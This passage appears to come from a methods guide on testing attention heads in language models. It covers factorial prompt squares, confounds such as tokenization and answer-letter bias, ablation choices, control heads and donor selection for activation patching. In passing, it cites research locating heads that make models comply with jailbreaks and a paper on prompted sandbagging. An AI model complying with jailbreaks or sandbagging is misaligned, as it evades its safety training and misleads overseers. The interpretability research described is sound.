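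### Context as the third factor

To find out what head C does, the researcher has to give the model other prompts. Three kinds are useful, and Floro and Benedetto's study has all of them. A *decision*, such as whom the programme should invite, tests whether the model acts on an association. A *direct question*, such as who has more to do with rosin, tests whether the model has the association. A *neutral item*, such as commuting, keeps the decision but gives the model no reason to prefer anyone.

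The three-way interaction is the difference between the pairing effect for the decision and the pairing effect for the direct question. Suppose the pairing effect is 1.4 for the decision and 4.0 for the direct question. If ablating a head reduces these to 0.4 and 1.2, the head probably helps the model retrieve the association. If only the decision effect falls, to 0.4, the model can still retrieve the association but uses it less in the decision.

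Neutral items such as commuting are another level of the item factor, but unlike rosin and sourdough, they have no tie to violinists or bakers. The difference between the violinist and baker scores on commuting therefore estimates the identity preference alone. Ablating head A would shrink that difference, while ablating head C would lower both scores, as it did on the other topics.

For head C, the researcher could also remove "either" and make the model choose between the violinist and the accountant. If the model is as likely to pick the violinist for rosin without C as with it, C probably affects only how likely the model is to name someone. If removing C makes the model less likely to pick the violinist here too, C does something more general.

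Context also includes wording. Wang put each definition in four settings: the rules of a game, a glossary, a technical document and a note about one passage. Average interference was positive in all four, ranging from 1.75 in the technical document to 3.15 in the game. In the same study, the wording of the question varied along with the items. When a word was redefined as its opposite, the prompt asked for a synonym, whereas the other three groups of prompts asked for "a word related to" it. Interference was 1.16 in the first group and between 2.54 and 3.97 in the others. Wang acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the question from that of the redefinition. Asking both questions in every group would have separated them.

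Changing the position of words can show that a head does something simpler than it first appeared to do. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examines how models use a neighbouring word to interpret an ambiguous one, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, a very small model, one head directed an average of 0.76 of its attention from the ambiguous noun to the word that settled its meaning. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", which showed that it was attending to the previous word regardless of meaning. A second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly".

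When a verb determined the meaning instead ("He swung the bat"), Pythia-14M used almost entirely different heads, while several heads in the larger Pythia-410M handled both changes. These results concern only attention patterns. Rivière and Trott ablated heads only on the original sentences, the only ones for which they had human ratings, so we don't know whether the heads also *cause* the right interpretation in the new wordings.

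### Confounds that belong to a single word

Identities also differ in ways that are not under study, such as how common, long or vague they are. These properties belong to the identity alone, so they go into $\alpha_i$. A square cancels them if their effect is the same for both items. A pair does not cancel them, so the only way to limit their effect on the result is to match the two identities closely.

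First names are hard to match closely on token count. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked nearly half a million first names against 12 language models' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Of these names, 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer, but only 4,052 were a single token in all 12. Among fairly common names, 47.2% of those associated with white Americans were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with black Americans. Part of this gap remained after controlling for name frequency and length.

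A name's association with race and its number of tokens can each affect a model's answers. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) swapped 686 names into questions about social situations and recorded which words made a wrong answer more likely to be chosen for each name. In BERT, these records nearly always distinguished two groups of names, both when the groups differed in race but not token count and when they differed in token count but not race. The results were weaker in two other models, perhaps partly because a name's length depends on the tokenizer. "Nancy", for example, is one token in BERT and two in GPT-2, so researchers have to match names by token count again for each model.

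Nayeem and Rafiei's procedure is worth copying. They formed 200 pairs of names. Both names in a pair came from the same racial and gender group, but one was a single token and the other was two or three. They matched the names in each pair on frequency, number of letters, spelling cues and how strongly the name signals the group. Even then, single-token and multi-token names led to systematically different internal assessments, for example of a job applicant's competence. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that the number of tokens is the cause, since nobody knows how often each name appeared in the models' training data.

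Token length also matters in a square because interventions act on positions. Blocking attention from a two-token identity removes twice as many edges as blocking it from a one-token identity, and copying activations from one prompt to another is simplest when the words line up. For this reason, Wang chose neutral words that kept both prompts the same length.

Substitutes should also be as specific as the words they replace. If "someone" replaces "the violinist", the score may fall because the model is less likely to choose a person when the prompt gives no information about them. "Someone" also has no matching topic, so unlike "the baker", it can't complete a square or take part in a rotation. If a study needs a neutral word, using several is better than using one, because even a bland word has some associations. Wang averaged over six for each item.

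### Confounds that belong to the combination

A square can't cancel anything that affects only the matches or only the mismatches. Nonsense is the most common example. In the radio prompts, the task is to *talk about* a topic, and a violinist can talk about sourdough. If the task had been to *rub it on a bow*, both sourdough prompts would have been absurd, and the model's reaction to absurdity would have mixed with its association between bakers and sourdough.

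Ivanova and colleagues limit this problem by labelling their words. A sentence about something that bounces can use only objects marked as able to bounce, and the full set has over 500 words with 28 restrictions of this sort. Some odd cases remained. In one item, a cooler was inside a car and Chao could not see it. This follows for a small object in a closed box, but a cooler in a car may be visible through the windows. The researchers found such cases by asking people to rate the items, which is worth doing for at least a sample of any new set.

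They also made five versions of the whole test that differed only in details such as names, objects and places. These details should not have mattered, yet the accuracy of two models varied by 7 percentage points between versions, compared with 2 for humans. Researchers can average out this variation by writing each square with several different sets of details.

Shared spelling can confound the matched pairs, just as nonsense can confound the mismatched ones. "Baker" and "baking powder" start with the same letters, so a head that copies or compares strings could produce a pairing effect even if it encodes nothing about baking. The earlier work on products and their makers had this problem with names like "Honda Aviator".

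Associations are also rarely one-to-one. Ballet dancers and baseball pitchers also use rosin, so a dancer would be a bad substitute for the violinist. The supposed mismatch would be a second match, and the pairing effect would look too small. Floro and Benedetto handle this by drawing substitutes only from groups tied to items that share no associated group with the item under test. The safest approach is to tabulate every identity and item and mark all known ties before choosing any squares. The table also needs a row for the second person in the prompt, here the accountant.

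### The order of the answers

Many models favour certain answer letters. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models four times on a large set of four-option exam questions, with the right answer under a different letter each time. With no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy varied by 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 6.6 for Qwen3-8B and 3.6 for the much larger GPT-5.2. With five worked examples, Qwen3-1.7B's variation rose to 56.9 points. Asking it to reason step by step before answering reduced the variation to about 5 points, but this is little use in a head test that reads the probabilities of the first answer token.

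The preference for a letter cancels if all four cells of a square list the answers in the same order and the preference adds the same amount to the log-odds in each cell. But the preference may depend on the prompt. Suppose "either" is always option (c), and the model tends to pick (c) when it is unsure. It is probably less sure on mismatch prompts, so the preference raises the log-odds of "either" more on those prompts, and the measured pairing effect includes this difference. Floro and Benedetto note this risk in their own design, which randomises the related identity between (a) and (b) but keeps the equal-treatment answer at (c).

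Three answers have six possible orders. Running the full square in each order takes 24 prompts, puts every answer under every letter equally often, and gives six separate estimates of the pairing effect. If these estimates differ by more than chance, the letter preference isn't constant. A smaller version uses three orders, moving each answer along one place at a time. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out that such shifts can't separate a preference for the letter "C" from a preference for the third place. That matters for studying the bias itself, but a constant preference of either kind averages out of the pairing effect.

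A score based on letters may also differ from the answer the model would write in full. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites evidence that, when the two disagree, the written answer is more robust to reordering the options. Comparing the two on a few dozen prompts would show whether the model under test has this problem.

### Checking the intact model

An ablation can only reduce a pairing effect that the intact model has, so researchers often drop prompts on which the model doesn't show the behaviour. For the patching experiments, Wang kept only redefinitions with single-token words and positive interference. This left 32 of the original 80 items in four models and 14 in a fifth.

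Dropping prompts is reasonable, but some prompts, like some shortlisted heads, pass by luck. Selecting with one wording and testing with another avoids this problem. Dropping single prompts or pairs also destroys the balance that cancels preferences, as happened with swarming in the rotation. Keeping or dropping all four cells of a square together preserves that balance. Either way, the conclusion covers only associations that the model has, and the write-up should include the number of dropped squares.

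### A design to copy

The table below shows one complete block, built on a single square. Every prompt also mentions the accountant. The third answer is "either" in the decisions and "neither" in the direct questions. Putting the ten prompts in all six answer orders gives 60 prompts, and running each with the head intact and then ablated gives 120 runs. A real test needs many such blocks with different people and topics, because the items are only a sample of those the researcher cares about.

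Each effect is the sum of the prompts' average scores, each multiplied by its weight in that effect's column. The three-way interaction is the decision pairing effect minus the direct-question pairing effect.

| Question | Named person | Topic | Pairing effect, decision | Pairing effect, direct question | Preference for violinists, neutral topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom should the programme invite? | Violinist | Rosin | +½ | 0 | 0 |
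| Whom should the programme invite? | Violinist | Sourdough | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| Whom should the programme invite? | Baker | Rosin | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| Whom should the programme invite? | Baker | Sourdough | +½ | 0 | 0 |
| Who has more to do with this topic? | Violinist | Rosin | 0 | +½ | 0 |
| Who has more to do with this topic? | Violinist | Sourdough | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| Who has more to do with this topic? | Baker | Rosin | 0 | −½ | 0 |
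| Who has more to do with this topic? | Baker | Sourdough | 0 | +½ | 0 |
| Whom should the programme invite? | Violinist | Commuting | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Whom should the programme invite? | Baker | Commuting | 0 | 0 | −1 |

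## Choosing the ablation and its controls

The head's state, intact or ablated, is one more factor to cross with these prompts. A language model computes the same probabilities each time it processes the same prompt, so any difference between the intact and ablated runs on the same prompt comes from the ablation.

If $P$ is the pairing effect, the part of it that disappears with the head is

$$D = P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{ablated}}$$

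In the radio example, $D$ is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 for head B and 0 for heads A and C. $D$ measures a three-way interaction between identity, item and the state of the head. Its value depends on how the researcher ablates the head, and it means little without the value for some other head to compare it with.

### Ablating one head and nothing else

In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers at every position. The model joins these into a row of 768 numbers and multiplies the row by a matrix called the output projection, which mixes the heads' outputs. To ablate one head, the researcher has to change its 64 numbers before this multiplication.

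Suppose a layer had only two heads that output one number each, 2 and 3, and the projection turned these into their sum and difference, 5 and −1. Setting the first head's output to zero before the projection gives 3 and −3. Setting the first number to zero after the projection gives 0 and −1, which removes part of each head's contribution and ablates neither head.

This mistake is easy to make, because programming libraries let researchers attach code to the output of a whole attention block. Juli Huang found it in existing code and measured its effects in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. Huang gave GPT-2 small four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, with the fourth word left for the model to predict. She ablated each of the 144 heads in turn, in both ways, and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The two sets of results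 had a correlation of only 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five again did not overlap.

A factorial design does not protect against this, since the researcher would remove the wrong numbers in every cell. Huang's code includes tests worth copying, which check that the ablation zeroes only the chosen head's numbers and that the original output returns when the ablation is switched off.

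The researcher also has to choose the tokens at which to ablate the head. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) gave models long rows of the letters B and C and measured how the balance of letters shifted the models' preference between two answer words. In Pythia-410M, zeroing a few selected heads at the last token of the prompt removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of this shift, depending on the order of the letters. Intervening on the same heads only at the letters removed less than 6%. Ablating at every token is a sensible default when the researcher doesn't know at which tokens the head matters, although it probably causes more general damage.

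### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right and none of Huang's simple sums. Accuracy on the sums was already zero, so it could not have shown any damage from an ablation. Near the ceiling, accuracy can show a large loss but may not show a moderate one. On the copying prompts, the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. An ablation could cut this to 30% without changing accuracy if the right word were still the most probable word every time.

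In a factorial test, floors and ceilings can also create spurious interactions. Suppose an ablation lowers the log-odds by 1 in every cell. On a match prompt that starts at log-odds of 6, the probability of the named person falls from 99.8% to 99.3%. On a mismatch prompt that starts at 0, it falls from 50% to 27%. The gap in probability between match and mismatch grows from about 50 points to 72, although the ablation had the same effect on the log-odds of both. Measuring in log-odds avoids this problem. Huang used log-probabilities for a similar reason, because they kept changing on both tasks.

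### What to put in the head's place

A head's output on a prompt $x$ is the sum of its average output over some set of prompts and its departure from that average:

$$z(x) = \bar{z} + \delta(x)$$

*Zero ablation* removes both the head's mean output $\bar{z}$ and the departure from it. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with $\bar{z}$, so it removes only the departure. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this decomposition to explain why the two methods can disagree about a head's importance. *Resample ablation* replaces the output with the head's output on another prompt chosen at random, so it keeps the mean but substitutes the other prompt's departure.

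Suppose each head in the radio example adds directly to the score. Head B then adds 0.5 on match prompts and −0.5 on mismatch prompts, while head C adds 0.5 on all four prompts.

| What replaces the head's output | Pairing effect, head B ablated | Average score, head C ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (head intact) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Zero | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Its average over all four cells | 0.4 | 0.8 |
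| Its output from a random cell | 0.4 on average | 0.8 |
| Its average over the prompt's own cell | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Mean ablation misses head C because C's output never varies, so replacing it with its average changes nothing. This is convenient for finding only the heads that pair people with topics, but it can't show whether the model needs C.

The last row is a mistake to avoid. If the researcher averages head B's output separately for each cell, the replacement still carries the difference between matches and mismatches, so B appears to do nothing. The researcher has to average over all the cells together and use that same average in every cell. Random replacements need similar care. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws one replacement per head and keeps it fixed across the model states it compares, so that differences between draws don't look like effects.

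The table gives the same pairing effect for B under zero and mean ablation because it is based on the assumption that scores add up. In a real model, the two ablations can have opposite effects. In one informal study, a hobbyist examined a feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, that became active when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. (A feature here is a pattern of activity that a separate network has learned to pick out of the model's activations.) Zeroing one head in the same layer cut the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing that head's output with its average raised the activity by 7%. The hobbyist had already drafted a write-up that credited the feature to this head. The test covered one layer of one model and its effect sizes came from a single run, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

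Larger comparisons are more reassuring about the choice of replacement. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for a set of maths word problems. Performance fell by about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated sets of components selected for six tasks in five models, and the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. Both studies removed groups of components and scored the model's answers, whereas the Gemma test removed one head and measured one internal feature. Results for single heads may well be more sensitive to the replacement.

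An earlier proposal was to look for the replacement that does the least harm. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a replacement can hurt the model in two ways. It deletes the information in the original output, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For instance, a value borrowed from a prompt about sourdough could make later layers treat the current prompt as if it were about sourdough. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant $a^*$ that keeps the model's output as close as possible to the original:

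$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M(x; a)$ is its output when the component always produces $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about the prompt. If replacing the component's output with zero or the average does more damage than $a^*$, the excess can't be due to lost information, because $a^*$ deletes just as much. Li and Janson tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Anna, Tom and the book. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. On these figures, most of the damage in an ordinary ablation comes from the replacement value.

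Optimal ablation takes more work in a factorial test because the researcher has to train a constant for every head, including the controls, on all the cells together, for the same reason that averages must come from all of them. It would also miss head C, since the best constant would be the 0.5 that C always adds. A reasonable compromise is to use the average over all cells for the main test, repeat the test with zeros, and treat the result as unsettled if it appears with only one of the two. Li, Khargonekar and Shen tried eight replacement rules, and the share of the effect removed fell as low as 52% for one order of the letters but stayed above 70% for the other three.

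### Changing where the head looks

All these replacements discard a head's entire output. If a researcher thinks a head matters because of where it attends, it makes more sense to change only its attention weights.

The bluntest way is to make attention uniform, so that each of $n$ tokens gets a weight of $1/n$. The head still copies information but no longer selects it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) did this to every head in a set of models, then to one head at a time, and found similar but generally weaker effects with single heads. Replacing each attention pattern with its average over the test prompts gave the same result. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) instead multiplies a head's weight matrix by a tiny number. When this is the query or key matrix, every attention score before the softmax falls close to zero,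 so the softmax spreads attention almost evenly.

Edge knockout is more selective. If the radio prompt mentions rosin before it lists the candidates, the researcher can stop only "violinist" from attending to "rosin". But in a factorial test, the remaining weights may grow more in some cells than in others. Suppose "violinist" gives 0.6 of its attention to "rosin" and "baker" gives it 0.1. After the knockout, the other weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 on the match prompt and 1/(1 − 0.1) = 1.1 on the mismatch prompt. This side effect depends on the combination of identity and item, as the pairing effect does, so a square can't cancel it.

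One alternative is to delete the weight after the softmax and leave the others as they are, so the head's total attention falls below one. Rescaling the remaining weights instead can change the result. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) estimates how many tokens a model must attend to if it is to predict text nearly as well as before. When tokens were ranked by attention weight, rescaling gave lower estimates than plain deletion in the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. When they were ranked by their contribution, rescaling raised one of Mistral's estimates from 9 to 11. *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* (2026) keeps the total at one by swapping two weights after the softmax. In the radio prompt, the researcher might swap the weights on "rosin" and the first token, though the head would then read more from the first token than it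 normally does.

A researcher can also weaken or strengthen an edge by degrees and look for a dose-response curve, in which a larger change to the edge produces a larger change in the score. Floro and Benedetto do this with the formula

$$o_{\text{scaled}} = o_{\text{cut}} + \alpha\,(o_{\text{intact}} - o_{\text{cut}})$$

where $o_{\text{intact}}$ is the head's normal output and $o_{\text{cut}}$ is its output after the knockout. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 cuts the edge, 1 leaves the head intact, 0.5 restores half of what the knockout changed, and 2 doubles it.

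Large values of $\alpha$ can produce negative attention weights, which a softmax never does. If the edge has a weight of $w$, the formula changes it to $\alpha w$ and multiplies all the other weights by $(1 - \alpha w)/(1 - w)$. Once $\alpha$ exceeds $1/w$, the other weights become negative, and the head is doing something that no ordinary text could make it do. For example, if the edge under test has a weight of 0.6 and the others have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, setting $\alpha = 2$ changes them to 1.2, −0.15 and −0.05. Floro and Benedetto go up to $\alpha = 3$ in their dose-response test, which exceeds the limit wherever an identity gives more than a third of its attention to the item. Values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 are always within the normal range.

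A smooth curve is some evidence that a head matters, but a head can matter without producing one, so a flat or ragged curve is only weak evidence against its role. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) looked for heads that make models comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. Multiplying these heads' outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had weak and inconsistent effects, even though removing the heads completely made a large difference.

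### What each control rules out

Ablating almost any head changes a model's output a little, so the researcher needs to compare the effect with that of the same ablation elsewhere. A *matched control* shares a possible confound with the test but lacks the feature being tested.

**Random heads** show whether ablating any heads would have had the same effect. Huang ranked GPT-2's heads on half of the copying prompts, chose the top five, and tested them on the other half. On average, ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats (natural-log units), which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. Huang then drew five heads at random 1,000 times. The average drop was 0.029 nats, and no draw reached 0.412.

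The number of draws limits how strong this evidence can be. If $k$ of $B$ random draws do at least as much damage as the selected heads, Huang's p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 1,000 draws and $k = 0$, this gives 0.001. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) repeats its random ablations five times for each number of heads. Five repeats are enough for a rough average, but even if the selected set beat all five, p would only be 1/6.

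Using a single control head is even worse. *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025) ablated one head under test and one control head in GPT-2, on one difficult prompt. Ablating the head under test made little difference, while ablating the control made the model's answer much worse. The control was the first head in the first layer, and the head in that position is one of Huang's top five in GPT-2 small, so it was probably a bad choice of control.

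**Heads from the same layers** rule out that the selected heads matter only because of their depth. In Xu's experiment with OLMo 1B, random first-layer heads accounted for most of the damage. Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, so they need this control too. Huang drew replacements from the same layers, excluded the five selected heads from the pool and never used a replacement twice in one draw. The replacements' average effect was 0.051 nats, still far below the selected heads' 0.412, and again none of the 1,000 draws matched the selected heads' effect. Huang's controls may have done so much less damage than Xu's because Huang averaged the effects of ablating one head at a time, whereas Xu removed five together.

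**A control edge** is another edge in the head under test. In the radio prompt, the researcher could cut the attention from "accountant" to "rosin" instead of from "violinist" to "rosin". The operation, the head and the topic are the same, so if both cuts weaken the pairing effect, the result doesn't depend on the violinist. Floro and Benedetto use this kind of control when they cut the edge from the unrelated identity to the item. It works best when the two edges have similar weights. Cutting an edge that carries 0.02 of the attention will do almost nothing, whatever the head does, so the researcher should report both weights in every cell.

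**An off-target task** shows whether the heads also matter for other tasks. Huang used the sums. Ablating the selected heads hurt copying by 0.139 nats more than it hurt the sums, so it must have hurt the sums by about 0.273 nats, two-thirds as much as copying. For random heads the same difference averaged 0.011 nats but varied widely, giving p = 0.078. In a rerun with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the selected heads' difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. These heads clearly affect copying in GPT-2, but there is no good evidence that they affect it more than they affect other tasks. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), so the same procedure can find heads that pass this test. GPT-2 can't do the sums, so a task it could do about as well as copying would have made a better comparison.

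Li and Subramani show that these controls can give very different results. With one method of selecting components, ablating a task's own components reduced accuracy far more than ablating random ones of the same number and type, a difference of 56% of the model's original accuracy. But ablating the components selected for the other five tasks reduced accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own, with a gap of only 0.7 percentage points. A second selection method gave a gap of 5.4 points. Someone who had run only the random control would have concluded that each task used its own set of components. Attention heads alone might be more task-specific, since the components shared between tasks in one Llama model were mostly feedforward networks.

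*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a more convincing pattern. Ablating four selected first-layer heads together cut accuracy on the task under study from 84.3% to 15.1%, while ablating four other heads from that layer left it at 84.7%. Both ablations did similar general damage, raising the model's average error in predicting ordinary text from 1.706 to 1.823 for the selected heads and to 1.802 for the others.

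### Running the controls in every cell

Running the controls only on the match prompts, where the behaviour is strongest, saves time but can give the wrong answer, because the pairing effect cancels damage that *subtracts* the same amount from every cell but not damage that *shrinks* every score.

Suppose that ablating random heads makes the model less decisive and multiplies all its scores by 0.7. In the radio example, with invented numbers, this gives:

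| Cell | Intact | Head B ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist, rosin | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Violinist, sourdough | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.42 |
| Baker, rosin | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.28 |
| Baker, sourdough | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Pairing effect | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.98 |

On the violinist-rosin prompts, ablating head B costs 0.5 and ablating random heads costs 0.6, so B looks unremarkable. Across all four cells, B removes 1.0 of the pairing effect and the random heads remove 0.42. B does contribute more than a random head to the pairing of people with topics, but general damage could explain up to 0.42 of its apparent effect. The useful comparison is therefore

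$$D_{\text{test}} - D_{\text{control}} = 1.0 - 0.42 = 0.58$$

The opposite error is also possible. If ablating the control heads leaves both match scores unchanged but raises both mismatch scores by 0.8, the pairing effect falls from 1.4 to 0.6. A researcher who looks only at the match scores will think that ablating the controls had no effect.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen ran their controls on the whole contrast. Ablating the selected heads removed at least 65.5% of the effect of the letters, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed between 2% and 7%. They then gave Pythia-410M sixteen short reports, some implying that an item was open and the rest that it was closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating eight heads selected on the letter prompts removed 43% of the effect of changing the balance of reports and lowered accuracy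 by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating matched random heads removed 6% of the effect and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Li, Khargonekar and Shen acknowledge that the selected heads might help to write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh the reports. A researcher could test this by asking the same question with other answer words.

Full controls need more runs but are practical for small models. Ablating each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small separately on the block of 60 radio prompts takes 8,640 runs. The researcher can then build thousands of random and same-layer controls from the stored results, as Huang did, without running the model again. Huang's whole experiment on GPT-2 took about 200 seconds on an ordinary processor. Reusing stored results works only for averages of single-head effects. If the test ablates several heads together, the researcher also has to ablate the heads in each control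 set together, on all 60 prompts.

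## Choosing the donor when activations are patched

Ablating head B weakens the pairing of people with topics, but it doesn't show what B's output contains. The output might encode that rosin suits the violinist, or only who the person is, which later layers compare with the topic. Activation patching can distinguish these possibilities if the researcher chooses the right donors. If a donor differs from the recipient only in its topic, patching can't reveal whether the head carries information about the person, and if the donor differs in every respect, a changed answer could have too many explanations.

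### The donor table

Suppose the recipient is the violinist-rosin prompt, which asks whom the programme should invite. The donor can have the same identity, item and context as the recipient or different ones, which gives eight kinds of donor:

| Identity | Item | Context | Donor | What a change in the answer could mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The recipient itself | A bug, since nothing should change |
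| Different | Same | Same | Baker, rosin | The head carries the identity, or whether identity and item match |
| Same | Different | Same | Violinist, sourdough | The head carries the item, or whether identity and item match |
| Different | Different | Same | Baker, sourdough | The head carries the identity or the item, but not just a match signal, since both prompts are matches |
| Same | Same | Different | Violinist, rosin, direct question | The head carries the question or its format, or the patch disturbed the model |
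| Different | Same | Different | Baker, rosin, direct question | The head carries the identity or a match signal in a form that works across questions |
| Same | Different | Different | Violinist, sourdough, direct question | The head carries the item or a match signal in a form that works across questions |
| Different | Different | Different | Baker, sourdough, direct question | Almost anything, including mere disturbance |

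The violinist-rosin direct question shows how much a new question alone changes the answer. The other direct-question donors are informative only if they change it by a different amount.

Changing only the person or only the topic also turns a match into a mismatch, so neither change isolates the pairing. Several donors together can. In the radio example, head A adds 0.5 to the score for violinists and subtracts 0.5 for bakers. Head B does the same for matches and mismatches, and head D for rosin and sourdough. Now add a head E, which passes on who the named person is. Later layers add 0.5 if that person suits the topic, subtract 0.5 if not, and do neither if E is missing. Ablating E would produce exactly the same four scores as ablating B, so the ablation test can't distinguish them. Patching can:

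| Recipient | Donor | Head A | Head B | Head D | Head E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist, rosin | Baker, rosin | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Violinist, rosin | Violinist, sourdough | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Violinist, rosin | Baker, sourdough | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Violinist, sourdough | Baker, rosin | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Patching A and patching E give the same results whenever the recipient is the violinist-rosin prompt, but different results when the recipient is about sourdough. Patching E then raises the score, even though neither the donor nor the recipient is a match, because the later layers compare the donor's baker with the recipient's sourdough. The researcher therefore has to vary the recipient as well as the donor. Using all four prompts of the square in both roles gives 16 combinations, four of which are checks for bugs. Running these in six answer orders takes 96 runs per head.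 The design also covers both directions of each patch, which can give different results.

If the named person is always option (a), a head that carries only the letter of the preferred answer could look like B. To check for this, the researcher can put the named person under (a) in the recipient and under (b) in the donor. If patching from a match then makes (b) more likely, the head probably carries the letter.

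### Swapping part of a pair

Head E is invented, but earlier work has separated an identity from what belongs with it. Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do language models bind entities in context?*, swapped the activations of entities and attributes and found that the model pairs them using vectors called binding IDs. Each entity has a binding ID that matches its attribute's. If a head's output contains a binding ID, moving that output to another prompt may link the donor's person to the wrong topic, or to nothing. In related work, Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning strengthens entity-tracking mechanisms already present in the base model.

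Wang has since used donor swaps to study how models keep a redefined word together with its new meaning. The prompts redefined a word as its opposite, such as "small means big", and Wang measured how strongly the model preferred "big" to the familiar associate "tiny". The donor prompts gave the same definition to a bland word. Wang patched the whole residual stream, so the results don't concern single heads. Patching the defined word, its new meaning and the later question word together restored most or all of the lost preference in five small models, with averages from 92% to 106% depending on the model.

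Wang then took the activation for the new meaning from a different definition and left the other two patches unchanged. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of definition and model, and the average was below zero in every model. These are the average changes in Gemma 2 2B, on the model's raw scale of scores:

| Source of the activation for the new meaning | New meaning ("big") | Familiar associate ("tiny") | Lead of the new meaning |
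|---|---|---|---|
| Same definition | +0.2 | −3.7 | +3.9 |
| Different definition | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

Both patches lowered the familiar associate's score, and the wrong donor lowered it more. A researcher who recorded only that score would have thought the wrong donor worked better. Recording each answer's score separately avoids this mistake.

Wang acknowledges a limitation of the swap. A different definition usually also has a different new meaning, so the patch may simply have replaced "big" with "cold". In the donor table's terms, the swap changed both the identity and the item. To show that the activation carries a link to the defined word, the researcher would need a donor that gives the meaning "big" to another word.

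### Donors that cannot supply the answer

When a donor has the same correct answer as the recipient, a successful patch may only have copied that answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) controlled for this by using donors that had no words in common with the recipients. The model saw examples of a three-word pattern and had to complete a new example. The third word repeats the first under the ABA rule ("lamp river lamp") and the second under the ABB rule ("lamp river river"). The donors contained ten examples and the recipients one or none.

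Wessel studied three groups of heads that earlier work had identified. Symbolic abstraction heads represent words by their roles in the pattern, symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the word in that role. The table gives accuracy on ABA prompts with one example. The two middle columns are for patches to the symbolic induction heads alone.

| Model | No patch | Donor with the same words | Donor with different words | Random heads outside the circuit |
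|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

A donor with different words can supply the rule but not the answer. Patching from such a donor kept the whole improvement in Llama, 69% of it in Gemma and 52% in Qwen. The heads seem to carry only the rule in Llama, but also some information about the particular words in Gemma and Qwen. Patching random heads moved accuracy by as much as 7.5 percentage points in this table, so a change of that size would be weak evidence about any particular head.

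Wessel also patched 16 of Gemma's 208 heads into prompts with no examples, which contained only the first two words. ABA donors raised the share of ABA completions from 1% to 56%, and ABB donors raised the share of ABB completions from 7.5% to 72.5%. The donors ended with the same two words as the recipient, so the retrieval heads' activations could have carried the answer itself. Wessel rules this out because patching the retrieval heads alone gave only 17.5% on ABA. This argument is less convincing for ABB, where patching them alone gave 42.5%.

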